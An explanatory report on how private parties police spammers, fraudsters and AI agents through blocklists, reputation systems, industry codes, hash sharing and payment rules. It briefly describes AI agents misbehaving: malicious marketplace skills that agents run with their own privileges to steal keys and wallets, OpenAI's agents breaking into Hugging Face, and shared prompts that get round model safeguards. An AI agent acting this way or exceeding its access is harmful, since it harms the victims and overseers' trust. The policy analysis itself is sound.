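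A receiving mail server can look up the sender's network address on a blocklist and refuse the message before reading it. Large mailbox providers also calculate their own sender scores from signs such as how many recipients mark a sender's mail as spam. Mail from a low-scoring sender may go to the spam folder instead of being blocked. Providers often limit how much mail they accept from an unfamiliar sender until it has built up a record, which also restricts honest newcomers.

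Spam can bring in money even when receiving servers reject most of it. In 2008, researchers monitored part of the Storm botnet as it sent about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. Servers accepted only 24% of them, probably because some senders were on blocklists and some addresses were dead. The emails led to 28 purchases of about $100 each. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet's output, and a rough estimate for the whole botnet was $9,500 in sales a day.

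Blocklists also affect innocent senders, for example when a hosting company gives a spammer's old address to a new customer. Such mistakes are hard to count because a blocklist's operator may not know who uses the list.

### e360 v. Spamhaus

In 2006 e360, an Illinois firm that sent marketing emails for other businesses, sued Spamhaus, a British non-profit that operates a blocklist, for listing it as a spammer. Hamilton (2011) recounts the case in the final appeal ruling, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*. Spamhaus objected that the US court had no jurisdiction over it, but then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. The court ruled for e360 by default, without deciding whether it was a spammer, and awarded it $11,715,000 based on an affidavit from e360's owner.

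The court also ordered Spamhaus to take e360 off its register of spammers and post a notice that the listing had been a mistake. Spamhaus ignored the order, according to Princeton CITP's *Spamhaus Tests U.S. Control Over Internet*.

e360 then asked the judge to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended. He refused in October 2006, in US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (2006). ICANN and the registrar were not parties to the case, and a suspension would have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful work through that domain.

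In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default ruling but threw out the damages and the order (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007). After a trial on damages alone, the judge awarded $27,002 in 2010. In 2011, after e360 had gone out of business, the appeals court cut the award to $3 because e360 had based its claim on lost revenue, not lost profit.

e360 was an unsympathetic plaintiff. Its owner repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and at one point it raised its claim to $135 million. But an innocent company would have faced some of the same obstacles. Spamhaus was abroad and could ignore a US order for a long time, and the case took five years. Spamhaus also blocked no email itself. It published a free list without recording who used it, so the appeals court doubted that its staff would know how many of e360's messages the listing had stopped.

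### Fake accounts at four cents each

Spammers can escape a bad record by buying new identities in bulk. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants. According to a summary by Canada's federal police, the RCMP, they bought 121,027 accounts, typically at $40 per thousand, so c in the formula above was about four cents.

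The merchants automated sign-ups using hijacked computers, fake email accounts and services that solve human-verification puzzles. This left patterns, such as similar usernames or forms apparently completed within a second. The researchers used these patterns to find several million more accounts from the same merchants. In active months, the merchants created 10 to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

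Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the merchants' accounts. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. Two weeks later they ordered another 6,879, of which only 54% were already suspended. The merchants had not noticeably raised their prices.

At $40 per thousand without refunds, a working account would have cost about 40 cents just after the suspensions, a tenfold rise, and 9 cents two weeks later. Even 40 cents is trivial next to a $500 fraud. The suspensions seem to have hit few honest users. The owners of only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged that 93% of those requests came from fraudsters. These figures don't count honest users who gave up without asking.

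Thomas and colleagues recommended making registration more expensive and screening accounts at sign-up. Waiting periods alone would have had little effect, because merchants already kept accounts in stock for months. An agent could now fill in each form at a human pace and with different details, leaving fewer of the patterns that exposed these accounts.

### Ratings for agents on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a protocol that lets anyone register an agent on a public blockchain and rate other people's agents, with no company in charge. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May, looking in particular for Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many fake identities to defeat a system that counts or rates identities.

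| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
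| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a single owner, since a company might fund wallets for its customers. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

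The protocol forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can evade this rule with a second wallet. The protocol also calculates an agent's score as a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that trick but not cheap manipulation. To raise an agent with n ratings averaging m to a target t, a cheat needs this many ratings of 100, rounded up:

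k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings to raise its average to 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent needed only one more rating. If an agent can create a new identity and rebuild its rating for a few cents, c and L are both close to zero and almost any theft is profitable.

There has been little money to steal so far, as the median agent in the researchers' payment data for Base had received 70 cents. The study did not test whether false ratings had cost anyone money. The protocol's designers warn against relying on unfiltered averages and expect other services to filter out fake reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

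The researchers recommend accepting ratings only from customers who can prove a payment or a completed task. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of either. Requiring proof would raise the cost of fake reviews, though an operator could still pay their own agent from another wallet and get most of the money back. The researchers therefore also suggest making influence more expensive as the stakes rise and limiting the combined influence of wallets funded from the same source.

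A buyer can't tell from a high reputation score how much money is safe to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the possible loss directly, by capping how much credit honest agents extend to a group they barely know. If honest agents extend a fraudster $50 in total, the fraudster can take at most $50, even by splitting into a thousand identities that vouch for each other.

### Cloudflare's trust records

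Cloudflare bases its records on the traffic it observes, so a bot can't improve its standing with fake reviews. Cloudflare distinguishes risk, the chance that a particular request will do harm, from trust, which a visitor builds up over time. Bots with "Verified" status must identify themselves honestly, and they lose the status if they abuse that trust.

One of Cloudflare's newer tools monitors visitors' behaviour throughout a visit, because suspicious behaviour often begins partway through. In one 24-hour period in 2026, the tool made 206 million assessments across more than 73,000 sites and services. Cloudflare also planned to let site owners treat bots differently based on how they behave, for example by making useful agents queue and leading malicious ones into an endless maze of generated pages.

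A fraudster can still abandon a bad record and return with a new domain and key. Losing verified status hurts the fraudster only if websites treat unknown bots worse than verified ones, which is the distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick described.

### Malicious skills with good reviews

Developers share add-ons for AI agents, called skills, through marketplaces. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a typical skill as a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent follows with its own privileges. ClawHub, one of these marketplaces, shows users each skill's download count, stars, version history and security scan results.

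In early 2026, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), attackers gave malicious agent skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated their downloads and ratings so that they appeared above the genuine ones. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, a requirement that anyone with a stock of old accounts could easily meet.

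Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count of over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of its listings. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, less than 0.2%. The first figure comes from a marketplace under attack, while the second includes only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers confirmed. Neither is a good estimate of the chance that a skill picked at random today is malicious.

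Security scans catch some of what ratings miss, but they also make mistakes. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that a new detector flagged 620 skills across seven marketplaces. Two of the researchers checked them by hand and confirmed 400, so about a third were false alarms. Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 had not been disclosed before and were on three marketplaces that already advertised security checks.

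Marketplaces removed all 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* after the researchers disclosed them. But removing a skill doesn't remove its publisher, and attackers republish the same skill under new names or new authors. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found 76 malicious skills, some of which may be copies of each other for this reason.

### Who should carry the reputation

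A reputation system could rate the model, one running copy of an agent, or the operator. A model's record can show, for instance, how often agents built on it obey a message to stop. But thousands of operators may use the same model, so a fraudster's behaviour would damage everyone else's rating and do the fraudster little harm.

A rating for a single copy of an agent is more precise, but the operator can delete that copy and start another. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identifiers for individual copies would work at scale.

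Copying agents creates a further problem. Suppose an agent's good standing is worth $180 to its operator, and the agent could steal $5 from a customer. Cheating one customer isn't worth it. But if the operator makes 1,000 copies that share the same record and each cheat one customer within the same hour, the operator can take $5,000 before the first complaint arrives and lose only $180. A marketplace could limit this by capping the total value of unfinished transactions under one record.

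*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that copying an agent's memory should not give the copy the agent's authority. Two copies may have the same memories, but only the authorised successor would continue as the original. Copies that run at the same time would need separate rules on who is responsible for what.

An agent can also change while its name stays the same. A travel agent with 5,000 good bookings may behave differently the day after its operator replaces the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends rechecking an agent's credentials after such a change and making them non-transferable. Under ERC-8004, however, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a fraudster could buy one with a good history.

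The operator is usually the best party to penalise, since it receives the money and decides whether to start again with a new agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses systems that permanently record who created each agent, so that new agents inherit their creator's reputation. It also discusses whether operators under sanctions should be allowed to create "new" agents at all. The operator's record could still list each agent's model and software to help customers judge individual agents.

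Even this works only if operators can't cheaply replace their identities. If a new shell company costs $100, the seller in the first example still profits by stealing $500. Cheap identities can also lead honest operators to abandon their records. Suppose an agent malfunctions and its operator fixes it. If recovering from the bad ratings would take a year, but a newcomer can earn a good rating in 20 weeks, the operator has a reason to register again under a new name.

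## Industry codes and shared threat information

A company that spots a harmful agent has little reason to warn its competitors unless they will warn it in return. Industry bodies try to arrange such exchanges and also write codes of conduct for their members. These codes can apply across borders without a treaty, because they bind whoever joins. Whether members follow a code depends largely on the consequences of breaking it.

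### Promises, standards and rules

People use "industry code" to mean three different things. The weakest is a promise, a company's statement of what it intends to do. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signers of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

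A technical standard describes how to do something so that different companies' products work together. Web Bot Auth, when it is finished, will be a standard for signing the requests that AI agents send to websites. Nobody will fine a company that signs them in some other way, but websites won't be able to check the signature.

The third kind is a rule backed by exclusion. A company that breaks it loses something it needs, such as the ability to take card payments. The rule may be worded no more strictly than a promise, but someone can refuse service to companies that ignore it.

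### The free-rider problem

Suppose ten AI companies sign a code that requires each to spend $2 million a year on monitoring agents, and the code's reputation is worth $5 million a year to each because customers and politicians trust signatories more. A company that signs but does no monitoring saves $2 million and still gets the $5 million benefit, as long as outsiders can't tell it apart from the others. If all ten do this, the code will eventually lose its reputation, but no single company can prevent that by paying its share.

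Following the code is the cheaper choice only if:

cost of following the code < chance of being caught × loss if caught

If the penalty is expulsion, which costs a company the $5 million, the chance of being caught has to be above 40%. If nobody inspects the members, the chance is close to zero and even a severe penalty has little effect.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems with industry codes. The companies with the worst conduct may be the keenest to join because they have the most to hide (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once the code's reputation protects them (moral hazard).

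### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied example of a code without penalties. The main US chemical trade association created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one bad plant damaged every company's reputation.

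Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which included over 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the code, but had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

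King and Lenox used pollution reports that US factories had to file with the government, which covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by how toxic it was:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ pounds that trigger an emergency report)

Spills must be reported at one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a factory that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. The researchers then estimated what a factory of that size and type would normally release, and tracked whether each company did better or worse than expected each year.

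Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than expected for their size and line of business. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. Weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a truthful report from the association that its members were getting cleaner would not have shown that the programme worked.

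Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look worse. The study also didn't measure accidents or the safe transport of chemicals, which the codes covered too. Still, the study is good evidence that a code can be detailed, well funded and compulsory for members without making them cleaner than their competitors.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added compulsory security rules with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

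King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which earlier research had found highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members competed less with each other, and a government regulator could act on its findings. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

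### How browsers punish certificate authorities

Browser makers enforce an industry code without waiting for a regulator. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser has a list of the authorities it trusts. If a browser maker removes an authority from the list, visitors to sites that use its certificates see a security warning. Those sites then have to buy certificates elsewhere, so the authority loses its customers.

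In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, mostly in Iran. The major browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days of the discovery in late August, and the company went bankrupt in September.

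Symantec was much harder to punish, because a large share of the world's secure websites used its certificates, and rejecting them all overnight would have put warnings on many honest sites. In 2017, Google accused Symantec of failing to supervise the issuing of certificates properly. Symantec disputed how serious the failures were but sold its certificate business to a competitor that year. Google's Chrome browser phased out trust in the old certificates and rejected the last of them in October 2018.

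Three features make this threat credible. Certificate authorities have to pass regular outside audits, and public logs of certificates let independent researchers find mistakes. Losing the trust of even one major browser makes a certificate nearly useless to an online shop. Browser makers can usually carry out the threat because websites can switch to another authority.

### Card security rules

Card networks enforce security rules through a chain of contracts. They require banks to make their merchants follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which sets out how to protect card details, for example by encrypting them when they cross public networks. A merchant that takes more than six million payments a year on one network's cards typically needs a yearly assessment, while most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire. If a merchant doesn't comply, the network can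 fine the bank, as it can when a merchant sells counterfeits. The bank usually passes the fine on to the merchant and can close the merchant's account.

An assessment only shows conditions at the time it took place. The US retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and two months later hackers began stealing about 40 million card numbers from its systems. Certificates for agents have the same weakness, since an agent can change after an inspection.

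### Sharing fingerprints of harmful files

Companies can also cooperate by sharing what they have found, which lets one company's discovery protect the others. The most developed method is hash matching, and it works on photos, videos and documents:

1. A reviewer at one company finds a file that breaks its rules, such as a video of a terrorist attack.
2. Software turns the file into a hash, a string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. Nobody can easily rebuild the video from the hash.
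3. The company adds the hash to a shared database, with a label describing the content.
4. Other companies calculate the hash of each file that users upload and compare it with the database.
5. If there is a match, each company decides under its own rules whether to remove the file, send it to a reviewer or leave it up.

The simplest hashes change completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the image does. PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about 128 places on average, while the hash of a resized copy might differ from the original's in ten. A company that counts anything up to about 30 differences as a match will catch most slightly altered copies. A higher limit would catch more of them but also flag more innocent images.

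Hash matching works best when a file is harmful wherever it appears, as with child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assessed 514,831 such images and videos in 2025. Trained staff grade each one by eye and a separate team checks their work, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Terrorist material is harder to judge because, as Tech Against Terrorism notes, context often determines whether it breaks a platform's rules or the law. A clip has the same hash whether one account posts it as propaganda or another posts it as evidence of a war crime.

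### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs the main shared database for terrorist content. At the end of 2024, the forum had 33 member platforms and the database held hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT (2025). Seven more companies joined in 2025, including Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox. *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that GIFCT activated its emergency procedure 14 times that year, twice as often as in 2024. The procedure helps members respond together when, for instance, an attacker's video is spreading.

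A mistake in a shared database can spread to every company that uses it. Meta had a similar problem with its own internal database. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon that criticised police violence in Colombia, and Meta's systems automatically removed copies of it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the company in 2022 for not taking the cartoon out of the database sooner.

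GIFCT reports on removals, and its members can give feedback on each other's hashes. But the companies control the organisation. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up its board in 2024, and a committee of outside experts and officials only advises it. The size of the database doesn't show how accurate it is, and an outsider who obtained the hashes couldn't tell which were mistakes, because hashes don't show what is in the files. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* led to recommendations for improving transparency and accuracy, which the organisation planned to carry out during 2025.

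### What the anti-spam industry shares

Mail companies have shared practices as well as data. Since 2004 many of them have met in what is now the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group. It is a permanent body, unlike the Conficker Working Group, which formed to deal with one worm.

One of its early recommendations concerned hijacked home computers, which sent spam straight to recipients' mail servers. The group advised internet providers to block these direct connections by default, since most home users send mail through their provider's server or a website and don't need them. This stopped a lot of spam at its source without anyone having to read the messages or identify the spammer.

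The group also recommended that senders authenticate their mail, but many didn't for years. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to do so, using the same technology as before. Companies that ignored the advice could no longer be sure of reaching Gmail's users, and Google later reported that the number of unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users had fallen by 65%.

### Why agents are harder to fingerprint

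A hash can identify a harmful video wherever someone uploads the same file, but an agent can do the same harmful job differently each time. If an operator twice tells an agent to find weak passwords in a company's network, it might try the mail server the first time and write a small program that tests the printers the second. The two sets of commands would have different hashes.

A shared fingerprint of an intruder's commands would also flag security firms that use the same commands with permission. When several companies each see only part of an agent's work, none of them can calculate a fingerprint of all of it.

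Companies can still share the parts that stay the same. Malicious skills are files, so marketplaces could use hashes to catch exact copies republished under a new name. Payment accounts, network addresses and prompts that bypass a model's safeguards are also worth sharing. All of these become less useful as operators learn to change them, and an agent can reword a skill in seconds, which changes its hash.

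### What exists for agents

The schemes below include some that AI companies wrote for their models in general, because few codes deal only with agents.

| Scheme | Who has joined | What it requires | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Sharing is voluntary, but members may use what they receive only for safety and security | No outside checker announced | No penalty announced |
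| Agent protocols, such as Web Bot Auth | Any developer who adopts them | Messages in the agreed format | The software that receives them | The connection or signature fails |
| AIUC-1 certification | Companies that apply | Controls on security, safety and reliability | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate, and possibly of insurance |
| Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies on the list of 10 November 2026 | Disclosure of risks, ways to shut models down, some outside testing | National authorities and outside evaluators, in general terms | No penalty in the text |
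| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing it | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Probably certified auditors | Not announced |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by six large AI developers. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses of this information, such as improving safeguards and detecting misuse. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members have exchanged material including collections of prompts that get round safeguards.

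The Forum reports that this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but hasn't published figures or examples that outsiders could check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of implementation and use unclear. The Forum has published more since then, but it still hasn't said how many warnings members shared or how many accounts they closed because of them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working attacks would help attackers.

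A bigger limitation for agents is that the agreement covers only threats to AI models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that runs a fake shop fits neither description well, even though a warning from one provider could stop its operator from moving to the next. Most victims are also outside the Forum. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two companies had to compare evidence directly because Hugging Face was not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies first and to explore channels with governments.

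Competitors who share information also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids coordination that harms competition. The Forum's director asked US lawmakers for clear guidance on what companies may share (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Without it, companies' lawyers are likely to advise them to share less.

### Protocols, certificates and insurance

Protocol standards for agents mostly deal with whether systems can communicate. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to outside tools and data. Its specification tells developers to get the user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this, so an agent still works if its developer skips the consent step.

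Certification adds independent checks. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Outside auditors examine a company's controls, and the agent must undergo repeated technical tests, which partly addresses the problem of agents changing after an inspection. AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents.

Insurance can turn a recommendation into a condition of doing business. In an invented example, a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, so an insurer expects to pay out $100,000 a year. If the controls in an industry standard halve that risk, the insurer expects to save $50,000 a year and can offer a discount of up to that amount. If the company can meet the standard for $30,000, a larger discount gives it a reason to do so. The insurer also has a reason to check the controls, because it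 pays if they fail.

This market is young, so insurers have few years of claims from which to estimate the risks. Some have excluded AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance also does nothing about operators who expect never to pay for the harm they cause, such as fraudsters nobody can find, because they have no reason to buy it.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face are on both lists. Stanciuc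 (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

For agents, the most relevant commitment is to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". This covers hosted models, which providers can already switch off, but not copies of open-weight models that other people run. Developers also agreed to support outside testing where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company that already allows some outside testing may not have to change anything.

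On shared warnings, the signers committed in general terms to early warning systems but agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. The declaration has no deadlines. The signers did promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the declaration's effect depends largely on what those authorities require. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, which is fair criticism based on the text alone.

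### When voluntary codes have changed conduct

Companies changed what they did or lost business under the voluntary codes for certificate authorities, the nuclear industry and bulk email. But critics often dismiss such codes as a show for the public and politicians, and that criticism does fit the early years of Responsible Care fairly well.

King finds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective self-regulation programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The pressure can come from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation. The browser and email cases suggest that a company with no legal powers can apply it too, if its service is important enough to other companies.

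The body also has to be able to enforce its rules without doing too much damage. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because it was small and easy to replace, but they needed much longer to drop Symantec. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and expelling any of them would leave a large gap in what the others know.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will face the same difficulty. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, but it can do so because the law requires most brokerage firms to join and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it when a draft executive order stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*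 (李) reports that the working group has not settled who can join and does not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations.

The new body could still become effective if other businesses required its approval. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover agents built on models that had not passed the body's tests, or a bank could refuse to connect them to customers' accounts. A developer that failed the tests would lose sales even if it was not a member. Fraudsters will never sign a code, so it can affect them only through what it requires of members, such as answering a victim's complaint within an hour or warning other providers when they close a fraudster's account.

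## Mistakes, self-interest and government pressure in private enforcement

A bank, host or website can shut out a harmless agent as quickly as a harmful one. The person who loses access may never learn why and often has nobody to complain to.

### Why a company may block too much

A company that serves a fraudster can face refunds, fines and bad publicity. If it turns away an honest customer, it usually loses only a small profit, while the customer may lose much more.

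Suppose a payment company thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer's agent is committing fraud. If it is, the company will have to refund $10,000 to the victims. If it isn't, the company earns $20 a year from the account and the customer earns $2,000 a year through it (all invented figures). Over a year, the expected effects of closing the account are:

- refunds avoided: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100
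- profit the company loses: 0.99 × $20 ≈ $20
- income the customer loses: 0.99 × $2,000 = $1,980

The company gains about $80 by closing the account, but the company and its customer together lose about $1,900. A customer who can open an account elsewhere the same day loses far less. But other payment companies have the same incentive and may turn the customer away too.

Most hosting companies, which don't have to refund victims, may block too little instead.

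### When most flagged agents are harmless

As with model providers' classifiers, most of a platform's flags can be false if harmful agents are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 agents visiting a platform is harmful, and the platform's filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 91% of the agents it flags would then be harmless.

| | Harmful agents | Harmless agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
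| Visit the platform | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Set off the filter | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |

Of the 1,094 agents flagged, 999, or about 91%, are harmless. The platform can truthfully advertise that its filter catches 95% of harmful agents, even though most of the agents it flags have done nothing wrong.

Human review helps, but less than one might expect. If reviewers correctly judge 90% of the flagged harmful agents and 90% of the flagged harmless ones, the platform blocks about 86 harmful agents and 100 harmless ones. At ten minutes a case, the reviews take about 180 hours.

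The same filter does much better where harmful agents are more common. Suppose 1 in 20 agents that try to redirect a seller's earnings to a new bank account is harmful. Out of 100,000 such agents, the filter flags 4,750 harmful ones and 950 harmless ones, so about 17% of the flagged agents are harmless.

### WikiLeaks

Companies have also deliberately cut off customers for what those customers published. On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing confidential cables from US embassies. Within ten days, Amazon had stopped hosting WikiLeaks, its domain name provider had dropped it, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered the companies to do this, and nobody had charged WikiLeaks with a crime for publishing the cables. The New York Times published some of the same cables and did not lose its suppliers.

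Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks a day after staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the company about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms, which required customers to control the rights to their content and not to cause injury. PayPal cited its ban on encouraging illegal activity when it cut off WikiLeaks' account, and one of its executives pointed to a letter in which the State Department told WikiLeaks that it was holding the cables illegally.

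Volunteers soon copied the site to hundreds of other servers, so losing Amazon's hosting did little to keep the cables offline. The payment cut-offs did more damage. WikiLeaks said in 2011 that they had cost it 95% of its revenue. In April 2013, more than two years after the first cut-offs, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local card processor to reopen an account that collected donations for WikiLeaks.

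### The Daily Stormer

In August 2017, a man drove his car into people protesting against a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed a woman. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, mocked her. Its registrar, GoDaddy, gave the site 24 hours to move its domain name. The site moved its registration to Google, which cancelled it almost at once. Cloudflare then stopped protecting the site from cyberattacks.

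Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, made the decision himself. He told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet, and that no one should have that power. The final trigger was a claim by people behind the site that Cloudflare secretly shared their views. Cloudflare's terms let it drop any customer at its discretion, so Prince didn't need to show that the site had broken a rule.

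Prince had no sympathy for the site, but he had misgivings about who should decide whether to drop it. Only a few companies can protect a website from large attacks, so dropping a site can let hackers take it offline. He thought such decisions should normally follow a legal process. Cloudflare gave a similar reason for hesitating over Kiwi Farms in 2022, before it dropped that forum too.

### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

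Payment companies can also change what a shop sells without contacting the people who make the products. On 11 July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked six payment companies, including Visa and Mastercard, to stop serving platforms that host games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse, according to 404 Media. Four days later Steam, the leading online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". Developers on Steam now had to meet the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, 404 Media reported in *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*.

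On 23 July itch.io, a shop for independent games, went much further and hid every adult game from its search and browsing pages. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that payment processors had begun to scrutinise the site. The campaign had started over a single game, which itch.io had already banned in April. According to GamingOnLinux (2025), creators got no warning, and itch.io then began checking all its adult content against the processors' requirements.

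It is hard to say who decided this. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allows all lawful purchases. Steam's owner, Valve, gave a different account in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said it had told the processors that it tries to sell only legal games, but they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Valve also said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, without success.

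Mastercard's rule lets it restrict anything that "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation", as quoted in Spilled.gg's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions*. Mastercard makes this judgement at its "sole discretion", according to TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship*. A game can therefore break the rule without breaking the law, and PC Gamer pointed out that the removed games were legal in the United States.

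Both companies' accounts can be true. Card networks fine banks whose merchants break their rules, so a bank or processor that is unsure what a vague rule forbids has reason to be stricter than the network. Mastercard then doesn't have to review any games itself. A developer who wants to appeal has to convince Steam, and Steam has to convince a processor that has to worry about its bank and Mastercard.

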